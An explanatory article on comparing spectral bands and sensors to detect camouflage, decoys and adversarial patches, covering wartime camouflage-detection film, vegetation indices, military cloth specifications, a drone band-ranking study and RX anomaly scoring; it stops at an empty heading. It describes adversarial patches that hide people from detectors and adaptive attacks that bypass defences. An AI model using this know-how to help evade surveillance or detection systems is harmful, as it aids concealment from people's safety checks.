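# Checking spectral bands and sensors against each other to detect camouflage, decoys and adversarial inputs

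## What cross-channel checks compare, and what they try to catch

A cross-channel check compares measurements of the same scene from two or more channels and raises an alarm when they do not fit together as they should for a genuine scene. A channel can be a spectral band, which is the light a camera collects within one range of wavelengths, or a whole sensor such as a radar. Aerial photographers used such comparisons during the Second World War to find painted equipment among trees. Researchers now study them as a defence for machines that recognise objects by camera, laser or radar, because people can craft objects that make the recognition software fail.

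Cross-channel checks rely on the difficulty of deceiving several channels at once. Green paint that matches a leaf to the eye may reflect far less near-infrared light, and a life-size photograph of a car registers as flat on a sensor that measures distance. Both fakes may have no visible flaw, because they were made to deceive in visible light.

### What a camera band records

The light that reaches a camera from a surface depends on the illumination and on the surface's reflectance, the fraction of incoming light that it reflects at a given wavelength. A band does not keep these wavelengths apart. It adds them up over its whole range and yields one number:

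S = ∫ E(λ) · ρ(λ) · q(λ) dλ

Here E is the illumination at wavelength λ, ρ is the reflectance, and q is the camera's sensitivity in that band. Different surfaces can produce the same reading S. Suppose a green band runs from 500 to 600 nanometres, with even light and sensitivity. A surface that reflects 10 per cent of the light below 550 nanometres and 20 per cent above it gives the same reading as one that reflects 15 per cent throughout. The reading also depends on the lighting, so a pale surface in shade can match a dark one in the sun.

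Colour film and colour cameras take three readings, for red, green and blue, so different spectra can still produce the same colour. Tarkington and Sorem (1963), in *Color and False-Color Films for Aerial Photography*, wrote that "a colorimetric match does not imply a spectral match". Tarkington (1953), in *An Aspect of Color Photography and Interpretation*, gave a sodium lamp as an extreme example. Its yellow light consists mainly of two wavelengths near 589 nanometres, but colour film reproduces it with a dye that passes a broad range of wavelengths, and the result still looks right. Tarkington, who worked at Kodak's research laboratories, warned photograph interpreters that the colour of an object on film does not necessarily identify it.

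A second band helps because paint that matches the background's reflectance well enough in one band may not match it in another. *Multispectral Color Aerial Photography*, a 1967 paper, requires the camera system to be calibrated before a difference between photographs is treated as a difference in the object's reflectance. Without calibration, the difference may come from the film or the filter.

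The channels that matter most are these:

| Channel | Range or signal | What it measures | Source of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible light | about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres | reflected light, as colour and brightness | sun or lamps |
| Near-infrared (NIR) | about 0.75 to 1.4 micrometres | reflected light just beyond visible red | sun or lamps |
| Short-wave infrared (SWIR) | about 1.4 to 2.5 micrometres | reflected light in a range where water absorbs strongly | sun or lamps |
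| Thermal infrared | about 8 to 14 micrometres | radiation that depends on an object's temperature and surface | mostly the object itself |
| LiDAR | laser pulses | distance, as a cloud of 3D points | the sensor's laser |
| Radar | radio waves | distance, and speed towards or away from the sensor | the sensor's transmitter |

The formula describes visible, near-infrared and short-wave infrared cameras. Thermal cameras mainly detect radiation that objects emit, so two panels of the same colour can look different in a thermal image if one is warmer. LiDAR and radar emit their own energy and mainly measure the position of a surface, so they complement a camera that records its colour.

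### Camouflage detection film

Photographers compared greens to detect camouflage before infrared film became practical. In *Filters For The Photographic Detection Of Camouflage*, a section of his book on aerial photography, Ives explained that foliage reflects a band of red light that most pigments do not. With the right filter over the lens, two greens that look the same to the eye differ in brightness or hue.

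Infrared film could show a larger difference, since living leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly. But Clark (1944), in *Photographic Materials for Aerial Photography*, recalled that the infrared aerial film of ten years earlier had been too slow for general use. Better sensitising dyes produced a film just fast enough, and a further advance in 1942 doubled its speed. The US War Department's *Camouflage* (1940), a field manual for engineers, already advised that camouflage materials must match their surroundings in both visible and infrared light to counter infrared photography. It recommended fresh vegetation for that reason, placed the right way up because the underside of a leaf photographs too light.

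A 1943 Kodak advertisement in the magazine *Home Movies* showed a model factory under netting, paint and artificial trees. The factory disappeared on ordinary film, but on black-and-white infrared film the real vegetation came out almost white and the camouflage almost black.

Kodak also put the comparison into a single colour picture. Walter Clark, a Kodak researcher, later credited the original idea to two colleagues in London, D.A. Spencer and A. Marriage, who thought of a camera that would take separate images in two colours. In his account, which Williams and Williams quote in *Reflected infrared photography*, the American laboratory turned this idea into a film with several layers. The laboratory made two-colour and three-colour versions, and according to Tarkington and Sorem, the military and scientific users chose three colours after seeing the results side by side. Kodak supplied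 the film to the Allied forces from 1942 as Kodacolor Aero Film, Camouflage Detection.

The film had three layers. One responded to infrared and formed cyan dye, another responded to red and formed magenta dye, and the third responded to green and formed yellow dye. All three were also sensitive to blue light, so a yellow filter on the lens blocked it. The film gave a positive image, so a layer formed less dye where more light reached it. Leaves reflected a lot of infrared, so little cyan formed, and the remaining magenta and yellow combined to make red. Green paint that absorbed infrared left the cyan in place, while the green light it reflected reduced the yellow, so the paint appeared dull blue. An interpreter could find the paint by its colour alone.

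The special film was convenient but not essential. Tarkington and Sorem pointed out that two simultaneous photographs, one infrared and one ordinary, could be combined into a print with nearly the same contrast between foliage and paint. Clark described the wartime film publicly at a meeting of the Optical Society of America in October 1947. A trade magazine's report of the talk, *Kodak Discloses Wartime Camouflage Detection Film*, reverses the colours, with red paint on green grass, which does not fit the layers Tarkington and Sorem describe.

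These accounts come mostly from the manufacturer. They show that the film could distinguish paint from leaves, but not how many hidden positions interpreters found with it or how often harmless objects caused false alarms. They also don't establish how long the advantage lasted. In May 1941, before Kodak began to supply the colour film, two inventors in Cleveland applied for a US patent on paint that would look olive drab and reflect infrared much as foliage does (*Process of preparing coating materials*, issued in September 1942). A 1943 Kodak advertisement mentioned that the company had helped to develop camouflage "which defies detection".

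### Three kinds of deception

The War Department manual distinguished between hiding an object under a cover, blending it into its surroundings, and deceiving the enemy with disguises and dummies. A cross-channel check can group hiding and blending together because both aim to make the observer find only background. The observer looks for such a target by searching for a spot that differs from its surroundings in at least one channel. A good cover may still defeat the search because every camera measures the cover instead of the object.

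With imitation, the observer instead sees a target where there is none, and has to know how the real thing would measure in each channel to reject the copy. Under the 1940 manual, a dummy needed only the right form and shadow, which troops could make from brush and debris. Bomber crews aimed by direct sight, so according to the manual, camouflage against bombing alone had to work only against direct observation. The effort a deception requires therefore depends on how many channels the observer uses.

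The third deception is the adversarial input, which someone deliberately makes to cause a machine-learning model to err. The research literature usually calls it an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, describes image changes that are too small for a person to notice but make the model assign the picture to a class the attacker has chosen.

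*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that changing individual pixels requires access to the camera system. Attackers who work in the physical world therefore alter the object instead. They usually use an adversarial patch, which *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) defines roughly as a pattern confined to one area that makes a model misbehave when it appears in a scene. A patch can work even if people notice it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with introducing the concept in 2017 and describes typical patches as small printed posters or stickers.

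*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a test in which volunteers went about normal activities in front of a camera whose software draws a box around each person. The software located them accurately without the patch but found nobody when they wore it, although a guard watching the same video would have seen people wearing a printed pattern. The effect was strongest from directly in front and weaker, though still usable, at 30 degrees to either side.

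Camouflage and adversarial patches call for different comparisons. With camouflage, the raw measurements may disagree, as when paint is green in visible light but dark in infrared. With a patch, the camera's image of a person may be accurate, and the error arises in the model that interprets it. A useful check then compares the model's conclusion with another channel. For example, a camera model may find no pedestrian where LiDAR returns a body-sized cluster of points. The two categories can overlap, since some researchers have made clothing with a natural-looking camouflage pattern that also misleads person detectors.

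### What the attacker knows

Any result for a check depends on the attacker it was tested against. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge, but can usually submit inputs and observe the outputs. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can often evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that an attack built on a substitute model often works on the real one too.

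An adaptive attacker knows how the check works and designs an input to pass it as well as fool the model. The Cleveland inventors did this with infrared photography. They knew how interpreters told paint from leaves, and designed their paint accordingly. Adaptive attacks have defeated many machine-learning defences. One pair of researchers cited by Vassilev and colleagues bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team circumvented thirteen defences. A buyer therefore learns rather little from a test that leaves out adaptive attackers if real attackers will be able to study the check. Such a test still has some use, because many real attackers make less effort. In one case in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, people evaded a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation.

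### Measuring a check

Most checks score how much the channels disagree and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases that trigger an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine cases that do.

Suppose testers run a check on 50 deceptive scenes and 200 genuine ones. It raises an alarm on 40 of the deceptive scenes and 10 of the genuine ones, which gives a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The testers then lower the threshold. The check catches 47 deceptive scenes (94 per cent) but also flags 40 genuine ones (20 per cent), so neither setting is better in itself.

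The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and an uninformative score gives 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it includes thresholds that no operator would accept. Two checks with the same AUC can have very different true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

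Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated goal. An input that fools the model but sets off the check counts as a success if the goal was only to fool the model, but as a failure if the attacker also had to go unnoticed.

These measures let us ask two separate questions about any cross-channel check, and a check can do well on the first and badly on the second. The first is whether disagreement between channels reveals deception. Dead leaves, a badly calibrated camera or two sensors that point in slightly different directions can also cause disagreement, and the false positive rate shows how often such things set off the alarm. The second is whether agreement shows that there is no deception, which depends on the deceptions the check misses. These include paint that matches foliage in infrared as well as visible light,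 and a garment with separate visible and thermal patterns that fools both kinds of camera at once, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent attacks.

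## Choosing bands that separate camouflage from vegetation

A band helps to find camouflage when the cover and its background reflect differently in it. Near-infrared light worked very well for this in the 1940s, but armies responded long ago, and much of the cloth and netting they now buy reflects near-infrared light about as strongly as leaves do. Anyone choosing bands therefore needs to know the reflectance curve of a leaf and which parts of it a particular material matches.

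### The reflectance curve of a leaf

Healthy green leaves of most species have similar reflectance curves. From 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, pigments determine the curve's shape. Chlorophyll absorbs blue and red light, and carotenoids also absorb blue, so a typical fresh leaf reflects only about 5 per cent of the light at 0.45 and 0.67 micrometres. Chlorophyll absorbs less green light, which leaves a low peak of 10 to 15 per cent near 0.55 micrometres. A paint that matches this part of the curve even roughly will look like leaves to the eye.

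Chlorophyll abruptly stops absorbing light just beyond visible red, so a leaf's reflectance climbs from around 5 per cent to more than 40 per cent between about 0.69 and 0.75 micrometres. This rise is called the red edge. It starts at a slightly longer wavelength in leaves with more chlorophyll, which absorb further into the red. As chlorophyll breaks down in autumn or during a drought, the edge moves towards shorter wavelengths and the leaf reflects more red light.

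Leaf reflectance stays near 50 per cent from 0.75 to about 1.3 micrometres, a range called the near-infrared plateau. Leaf pigments absorb little light here, so reflectance depends mostly on the leaf's structure. The inside of a leaf is a loose mass of wet cells with air gaps between them, and light changes direction at every boundary between a cell wall and air. After many such changes, about half the light leaves through the upper surface and most of the rest passes out underneath. In a hedge or a tree, the leaves below reflect some of that light back up, so several layers of leaves can reflect more than one leaf alone.

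Beyond the plateau, water shapes the leaf's reflectance curve. Liquid water absorbs weakly near 0.97 and 1.2 micrometres and strongly near 1.45 and 1.94, where light makes its molecules vibrate. The leaf's reflectance drops to about 15 per cent at 1.45 micrometres and rises to about 30 per cent near 1.65. It then falls to around 5 per cent at 1.94 and rises to only 15 or 20 per cent near 2.2. These dips become shallower as a leaf dries. Individual leaves can differ from these figures by several percentage points.

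### Vegetation indices

A vegetation index combines two or more bands into a number that is high for living plants. The best known is the normalised difference vegetation index:

NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

NIR and red are the reflectances in the two bands. Dividing by their sum removes most of the effect of brightness, so a shadow that halves both readings leaves NDVI unchanged. A small error remains because the light in real shade has relatively more blue and less infrared.

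The red-edge version, NDRE, replaces the red band with one at about 0.72 micrometres:

NDRE = (NIR − red edge) / (NIR + red edge)

The reflectance curve is steep at the red edge, so a small shift in the edge changes the NDRE reading a lot. NDRE can therefore reveal a material that is dark in red and bright in near-infrared, as a leaf is, but rises between them at the wrong wavelength. The same formula works for water if a short-wave infrared band replaces the red-edge band: (NIR − SWIR) / (NIR + SWIR).

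With illustrative reflectances, chosen only to show the arithmetic, the indices come out as follows:

| Surface | Red | Red edge | NIR | SWIR (1.45 µm) | NDVI | NDRE | Water index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary green paint | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Dry net, matched in NIR | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

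NDVI easily separates the paint from the leaf but hardly separates the net from it. A threshold strict enough to flag the net, with its NDVI of 0.76, would also flag many genuine plants. NDRE widens the gap between net and leaf from 0.06 to 0.14, and the water index widens it to 0.48 because the net stays bright at a wavelength where water makes the leaf dark.

Outdoors, the gap is usually smaller. Water vapour in the air absorbs sunlight at nearly the same wavelengths as water in leaves, so little light reaches a camera at the wavelengths where leaves absorb most. An operator can light a nearby target with a lamp, or move to a band where the air absorbs less. At 1.65 micrometres, with reflectances of 0.30 for the leaf and 0.42 for the net, their water indices are 0.25 and 0.03. The difference of 0.22 is less than half the separation at 1.45 micrometres, but more than three times the separation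 in NDVI.

A water index measures moisture, so dry grass, bark and dead leaves, which contain little water, can resemble a camouflage net and cause false alarms. A net soaked by rain may also look more like a leaf than it did in a dry laboratory.

### What armies require of camouflage cloth

Camouflage detection film influenced the camouflage that armies later ordered. US requirements for camouflage greens set upper and lower limits on red and infrared reflectance, and a minimum ratio of infrared to red, so that each green would appear the right colour on the film. A minimum ratio is equivalent to a minimum NDVI. If a material reflects r times as much infrared as red light, its NDVI is (r − 1) / (r + 1), so a required ratio of 5 guarantees an NDVI of at least 0.67.

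Later cloth specifications set reflectance limits at a series of wavelengths. For the light green of the US woodland pattern, the permitted range rises from 10–22 per cent at 680 nanometres to 60–90 per cent at 860, which roughly follows the red edge. *MIL-DTL-44436B*, a US military specification for camouflage cloth, requires one class of black cloth to reflect no more than 13 per cent at 660 nanometres but at least 39 per cent at 840. Any cloth that meets both limits has an NDVI of at least 0.5, although it looks black.

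The same specification does not require every green to match a leaf. It limits the reflectance of Foliage Green, one of the colours in the US Army's Universal pattern, to between 18 and 32 per cent at 760 nanometres, where a fresh leaf reflects well over 40. The pattern was a compromise for several kinds of terrain, and it could still stand out among summer leaves in a near-infrared image. An analyst deciding whether to use the near-infrared band therefore needs to know a uniform's colour and pattern as well as whether it meets a military specification.

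Camouflage specifications also allow some differences in reflectance. *Changes to Camouflage Spectral Reflectance Requirements* (2019), a briefing from the U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command Soldier Center, describes a change from separate targets at each wavelength to a single near-infrared target with a tolerance. Under the briefing's pass rule, a woodland garment can miss the limits at up to three of 14 wavelengths, and a garment for arid terrain can miss them at up to three of nine, or a third.

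These tests cover a short stretch of the spectrum. *Specification for cloth nyco multicam ow repellent treated* (2020), from the Canadian government's procurement site CanadaBuys, calls for measurements every 20 nanometres from 600 to 860. The US woodland limits also end at 860. A manufacturer can meet requirements like these without controlling how the cloth reflects in the rest of the near-infrared or in the water bands.

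Paint that meets NATO standards may not hide a vehicle, even within the range those standards cover. *Hüperspektraalsensoorika rakendamine militaarobjektide signatuuride tuvastamiseks ja varjamiseks*, an Estonian study, used two hyperspectral cameras, which record a detailed spectrum at every pixel, to cover 400 to 1,700 nanometres. The Estonian Defence Forces' colours met the relevant NATO standards in the infrared, but their vehicles still stood out clearly. The researchers were most concerned about 600 to 700 nanometres, where chlorophyll absorbs light and the paints, which contain none, do not closely match the spectrum of a leaf. This gives buyers a reason to consider several narrow bands around the red edge before paying for a short-wave infrared camera, which usually costs much more.

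### Materials that imitate more of the curve

The mismatch can be larger at longer wavelengths. Ho (2012), in *Imaging and reflectance spectroscopy for the evaluation of effective camouflage*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, warned that short-wave infrared and multiband cameras make conventional camouflage ineffective. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional camouflage against VIS-NIR hyperspectral, MIR intensity, and MIR polarization imaging*, photographed a single piece of commercial camouflage cloth against vegetation with two hyperspectral cameras and compared each pixel's spectrum with that of the plants. One of their comparison methods classed the cloth's dark green areas as vegetation from 0.4 to 1.0 micrometres, but none of it from 0.9 to 2.5 micrometres.

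The team compared the cloth with a coating they had designed to imitate leaves over the full range. A typical pixel of the coating was about 96.9 per cent similar to the vegetation from 0.4 to 2.5 micrometres. The coating has a green peak, a steep red edge, a near-infrared plateau and lower reflectance in the water bands. The software classed most of it as vegetation in both ranges, and two other comparison methods gave similar results. If coatings like this reach the field, a short-wave infrared band will no longer reliably reveal them.

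The similarity score may understate the differences between the coating and leaves, because the two strong water dips take up only a small part of the long spectrum it covers. Qin and colleagues describe the coating's decline beyond 1.3 micrometres as mild, so a test that measures only the depth of a dip might separate the coating from leaves even where a whole-spectrum comparison does not. The classification also depends on the threshold, which the researchers set at 98.2 per cent similarity for the shorter range and 96 per cent for the longer one.

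The coating also emits only about 70 per cent as much thermal radiation as a perfect emitter at the same temperature, so a warm object looks cooler than it is. Qin and colleagues estimate that it could hide objects of up to 62 °C in surroundings at 35 °C. This low emission can also reveal an object when its engine is off, because the object then looks colder than its surroundings. The team also lists moisture uptake and heat stability as problems to solve before wider use.

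Other recent materials match different parts of the problem:

- Xie, Zu and colleagues, in *A Hyperspectral Camouflage Colorant Inspired by Natural Leaves*, aimed at the pigment region. They developed a colorant whose absorption resembles that of chlorophyll, for coatings that match leaves at different growth stages and in different seasons. This is the region where the Estonian vehicles stood out most.
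- Wetzel (2025), in *Using Optical Spectroscopy to Develop Camouflage Technology*, describes a patterned material that covers visible to short-wave infrared light as well as thermal infrared, terahertz and microwave bands. Its deviation from plant spectra was below 0.2. This figure and the 96.9 per cent similarity come from different measures, so they do not tell a buyer which material is closer to a leaf.
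- *Broadband opto-thermal camouflage and infrared encrypted communication via inverse design* tested patterned samples made on silicon wafers and mounted on a temperature-controlled cube. The researchers chose the colours to demonstrate the material and did not strictly follow current military specifications.

All of these materials are at an early stage, and the leaf-like ones are designed for green surroundings and would be easy to find on bare ground. In *Nanostructural engineering presents an opportunity for next-generation multi-dimensional camouflage*, a commentary on Qin and colleagues' coating, Wei and Du (2026) say that future versions need to emit less thermal radiation where the target is much warmer than its surroundings. For deserts, designers would have to reproduce the subtle absorption features of minerals in sand and soil.

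### How the MUDCAD-X study ranked the bands

Spectra of materials show the wavelengths at which they differ, but a camera records whole scenes with shadows, mixed vegetation and wrinkled nets. *Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery* (Hupel and Stütz, 2023) measured how well six bands exposed camouflaged targets outdoors. The team placed thirteen targets on similar-looking ground at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, including nets, tarpaulins, artificial turf and four people in uniform. A drone photographed them from directly above on three days, in May, August and November, and the team moved the targets between flights. The resulting dataset, MUDCAD-X, contains 853 multiband images.

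The bands were blue (475 nanometres), green (560), red (668), red edge (717), near-infrared (842) and thermal infrared (centred on 10.5 micrometres). None was in the short-wave infrared, so the study cannot show how a water-absorption band would have ranked.

Hupel and Stütz scored each band with a Target Visibility Index:

TVI = (μT − μB)² · (1 − 2σT)² · (1 − 2σB)²

Here μT and μB are the mean pixel values of the target and the background on a scale from 0 to 1, and σT and σB are their standard deviations. The index is high when the two means are far apart and both areas are uniform. Suppose a net averages 0.3 and its background 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The TVI is then 0.09 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.037, so even a plainly visible net can have a low score. The index also treats everything outside the target as background, so a dark net scores about the same in the open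 as in the shadow of nearby trees, even though a person would find it much harder to see in the shadow.

The researchers ranked the bands by TVI in each training image and added up the ranks to get an overall order:

| Targets | Bands, from most to least informative |
|---|---|
| All | thermal, near-infrared, red edge, red, blue, green |
| Green | near-infrared, thermal, red edge, green, blue, red |
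| Grey | near-infrared, blue, red edge, red, green, thermal |
| Yellow | red, blue, thermal, green, red edge, near-infrared |

Thermal infrared ranks first overall, although it does not rank first for any of the three target colours. Near-infrared ranks first for green and grey targets but last for yellow ones, which is probably why it does not rank first overall.

The top-ranked band was usually not the most informative one for a given image. Near-infrared was the most informative in only 31.2 per cent of the test images with green targets, and red in only 31.1 per cent of those with yellow targets. Hupel and Stütz did better with software that predicted the best band from the texture of the ordinary visible image. Their strongest method chose the most informative band in 57.3 per cent of the images with green targets and 49.5 per cent of those with yellow ones. All the targets had appeared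 in the training data, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar camouflage.

The colour groups also hide large differences between materials. Hupel's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Sensor Performance Modelling for Camouflage Detection in Airborne Multispectral Imagery*, uses the same dataset and gives average scores for each type of target. A green net with an irregular, three-dimensional surface scored 0.026 in the near-infrared, well above its score in any visible band. A flat green net scored only 0.005 in the near-infrared, less than its 0.009 in green light. Relying on the near-infrared because the targets were green would therefore have helped little with the flat net.

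In these averages, the red-edge and near-infrared bands score highest, at 0.023 each, followed by thermal infrared at 0.017. The earlier ranking put thermal first. The difference may come from the people in uniform, who stood out well in the thermal band. They made up about 35 per cent of the marked targets in the dataset, but these averages give every type of target equal weight. A team that mainly searches for people should give more weight to the earlier ranking.

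Hupel also used a computer search to find the band combinations that made the targets most visible on average. Of all the pairs tried in a normalised difference, the best was near-infrared and thermal, rather than the near-infrared and red used in NDVI. A more flexible two-band formula, with adjustable weights, combined green with the red edge. It reached an average of 0.034 and made the artificial hedge more than three times as visible as the best single band did. But all four optimised combinations made the flat green net harder to see than the green band alone did, and they also did poorly on yellow targets. Because the search maximised the average, large gains on some targets could outweigh losses on others. Someone who expects a well-matched net should therefore check the scores for that kind of net before choosing the combination with the best average.

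### Matching the bands to the scene

The choice of bands depends first on the background. NDVI, NDRE and a water index distinguish living plants from other materials, so they help most when the background is living vegetation. On gravel, sand or dead grass, the camouflage and its surroundings may both lack chlorophyll and water, so these indices may not separate them. In MUDCAD-X, the red and blue bands were the most informative for yellow targets, and near-infrared was the least informative.

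A search team can compare materials and backgrounds before any flight. Dethye and Vandewal (2025), in *Evaluation of military camouflage using hyperspectral satellite data*, matched laboratory spectra of camouflage fabrics with every pixel of a satellite image, from 380 to 2,500 nanometres, to map where each fabric would blend in well or badly. They designed the method to assess fabrics, but a search team could run the same comparison on separate parts of the spectrum to see which bands reveal the fabric in a given landscape. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Characteristics of Camouflage Materials Based on Hyperspectral Remote Sensing*, similarly compared the spectra of nine common camouflage materials and backgrounds. They found differences between several groups of materials that were hard to tell apart in visible images, and offered these differences as a guide to choosing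 bands.

The background changes with the season even when the camera and the cover stay the same. As leaves lose chlorophyll, their NDVI falls, so a threshold set in June can flag real foliage in October. A net that matches fresh leaves may also become easier to find among brown ones. The MUDCAD-X rankings combine all three recording days, so they do not show how the order changed between May and November. A team should therefore measure real vegetation near the search area on the day of the search, or at least in the same season. Thermal contrast can change within hours because a net and the plants around it warm and cool at different rates. They may briefly look the same around dawn or dusk.

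The number of bands worth paying for then depends on the likely cover. Red and near-infrared may be enough for ordinary green paint or a cheap tarpaulin among summer leaves. A red-edge band and a short-wave infrared band are sensible additions against military cloth and netting, which may match vegetation well in the near-infrared but poorly in other bands. Thermal infrared is worth including if the targets are people or vehicles whose engines have recently run. No single band is a safe choice against a coating made to imitate the whole leaf spectrum, so the buyer should test a sample of the material in the exact bands the camera will use.

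## Computing the cross-band test and measuring what it finds

Once a team has chosen its bands, software has to combine them into one score per pixel and decide which scores deserve an alarm. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Calibrate the readings, as far as the score requires it.
2. Align the bands, so that a given pixel shows the same spot on the ground in each of them.
3. Model the background, usually by its average reading in each band and by how the bands vary together.
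4. Score each pixel by how poorly it fits the model.
5. Set a threshold and mark every pixel that scores above it.
6. Remove isolated specks that are too small to be a target.

Pixels can be scored by anomaly detection or spectral matching. Anomaly detection flags pixels that differ from the rest of the scene and needs no information about the camouflage. Spectral matching flags pixels that resemble a material whose spectrum has already been measured. Matching can be more accurate, but a reconnaissance team usually has no sample of the other side's nets, so Hupel chose anomaly detection for the Munich drone experiments.

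### The Reed–Xiaoli score

Most of the drone experiments use the Reed–Xiaoli (RX) score, which Reed and Yu published in 1990, or a variant of it. Write a pixel's readings in k bands as a column of numbers, x, and the average background reading as μ. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each band on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of bands elsewhere, so it records which bands tend to be bright together. If the background follows a multivariate normal distribution, the probability density of a reading is

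p(x) = (2π)^(−k/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp[−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The factors in front of the exponential are the same for every pixel. The least probable pixels are therefore those with the largest value of

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single band, the RX score is the square of a pixel's distance from the background mean, measured in standard deviations. With several bands, a deviation counts for more if it is in a direction in which the background varies little.

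Suppose there are two bands, a and b, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sunlit leaves are bright in both and shaded leaves dark in both, so the bands have a correlation of 0.9. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated. Divided by √2, the sum has a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the difference has a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The score becomes

d² = (a + b)² / (2 × 1.9) + (a − b)² / (2 × 0.1)

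A pixel at (+1, +1) scores 4 / 3.8, or about 1.05. A pixel at (+1, −1) scores 4 / 0.2, or 20. Each reading is one standard deviation from the mean, so neither band looks unusual alone. The second pixel stands out because the two bands almost never deviate this far in opposite directions.

A team can also use the normal distribution to choose a threshold. With two bands, the share of background pixels that score above d² is exp(−d²/2), which is 59 per cent for a score of 1.05 and about one in 22,000 for a score of 20. A false positive rate of 1 per cent requires a threshold of 9.2 with two bands and 18.5 with seven, because each extra band adds random variation to the score. Real scenes mix grass, gravel and shadow and do not follow a normal distribution closely, so the team should check the threshold on pictures of genuine background.

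### Calibration and alignment

A camera's raw readings depend on its settings as well as on the scene. *A real-time UAS hyperspectral anomaly detection system* (Watson, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone camera that records one line of ground at a time and adjusts its gain at every line. Without a correction, the same patch of grass could give different readings in neighbouring lines and raise an alarm. The team's software corrects for the gain and for the sensor's uneven sensitivity.

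It skips the further conversion to reflectance, which would require a panel of known reflectance on the ground, a separate sensor for the incoming light, or a model of the weather. The conversion would not change RX scores, because it applies the same linear operation to every pixel. If each reading x becomes Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix, the mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, so A and b cancel out of d².

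The argument fails where the light differs from one pixel to the next. A net in the shade receives less light than one in the sun, and a conversion that uses a single value for the light does not correct for the difference. Spectral matching usually does need reflectance, because the reference spectrum was measured under different light.

The bands must be aligned even when the score works on raw readings. Many multispectral cameras have a separate lens for each band, so each band shows the ground from a slightly different position. In the two-band example, suppose a sunlit leaf at (+1, +1) is next to a shaded gap at (−1, −1). Both score 1.05. If the second band is shifted by one pixel, the software can pair the leaf's first reading with the gap's second, giving (+1, −1) and a score of 20. Poor alignment can therefore cause false alarms around ordinary leaves and branches. Wind can have the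 same effect if a camera records its bands one after another, because a leaf that moves between recordings covers different pixels in different bands.

A line-scan camera like the one Watson and colleagues flew largely avoids both problems because it records all the bands of a line together. The drone's wobble then distorts the shape of the picture but not the comparison between bands, so their software can score the pixels first and correct the shape afterwards.

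### Global and local backgrounds

The simplest version, global RX, computes one mean and one covariance matrix from the whole picture, including any target, so a large target becomes part of its own background. Suppose a net fills 10 per cent of the picture, its average reading is the (+1, −1) of the example, and readings vary as much within the net as outside it. Including the net in the model cuts the score of its average reading from 20 to about 5.8. For a net this size, that score cannot exceed 9, however much the net's spectrum differs from the background.

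Global RX also performs poorly when the picture contains several kinds of terrain. For example, it may miss a grey sheet on grass if a nearby road makes grey common in the picture as a whole.

Local RX computes a new background for each pixel from its surroundings. It places two square windows around the pixel and takes the mean and covariance from the ring between them. The inner window should be about twice as wide as the target, so that the ring stays clear of the target even when the pixel lies at the target's edge. The outer window should be small enough to cover only one kind of terrain.

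The ring must still contain enough pixels to estimate the covariance. With windows 5 and 15 pixels wide, it holds 225 − 25 = 200 pixels. That is enough for seven bands, but the estimate is unreliable for a hyperspectral camera with 150 bands, and its covariance matrix cannot be inverted if the ring holds 150 pixels or fewer. Users of such cameras can merge neighbouring bands or choose a larger outer window.

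### Matching a known spectrum

If a team does have a sample of the material, it can compare each pixel with the sample's spectrum, t. The spectral angle treats both spectra as arrows and measures the angle between them:

cos θ = (x · t) / (|x| |t|)

A small angle means a close match. Halving all the readings shortens the arrow without turning it, so moderate shade has little effect. The angle between the leaf and the dry net in the earlier table of vegetation indices is about 7 degrees across red, red edge and near-infrared. Adding the short-wave infrared band widens it to about 23 degrees.

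The spectral angle ignores how the background normally varies. The adaptive cosine estimator (ACE) includes this variation by using the same inverse covariance as RX:

ACE = (tᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)² / [(tᵀ Σ⁻¹ t)(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)]

Here x and t are both differences from the background mean. The result ranges from 0 to 1, and a value of 1 means the pixel departs from the background in exactly the direction of the known material.

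ACE is useful when a pixel contains both net and foliage. Suppose a net with reading (+1, −1) fills half a pixel and average background fills the other half. The pixel's reading is then (+0.5, −0.5). Its RX score drops from 20 to 5, a score that about 8 per cent of normally distributed background pixels would exceed, but its ACE value stays at 1. However, ACE ignores how far a pixel is from the mean, so a background pixel that differs only slightly can also get a high value if it differs in the same direction as the net. This happens more often with few bands than with many.

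### The MUCAD experiment

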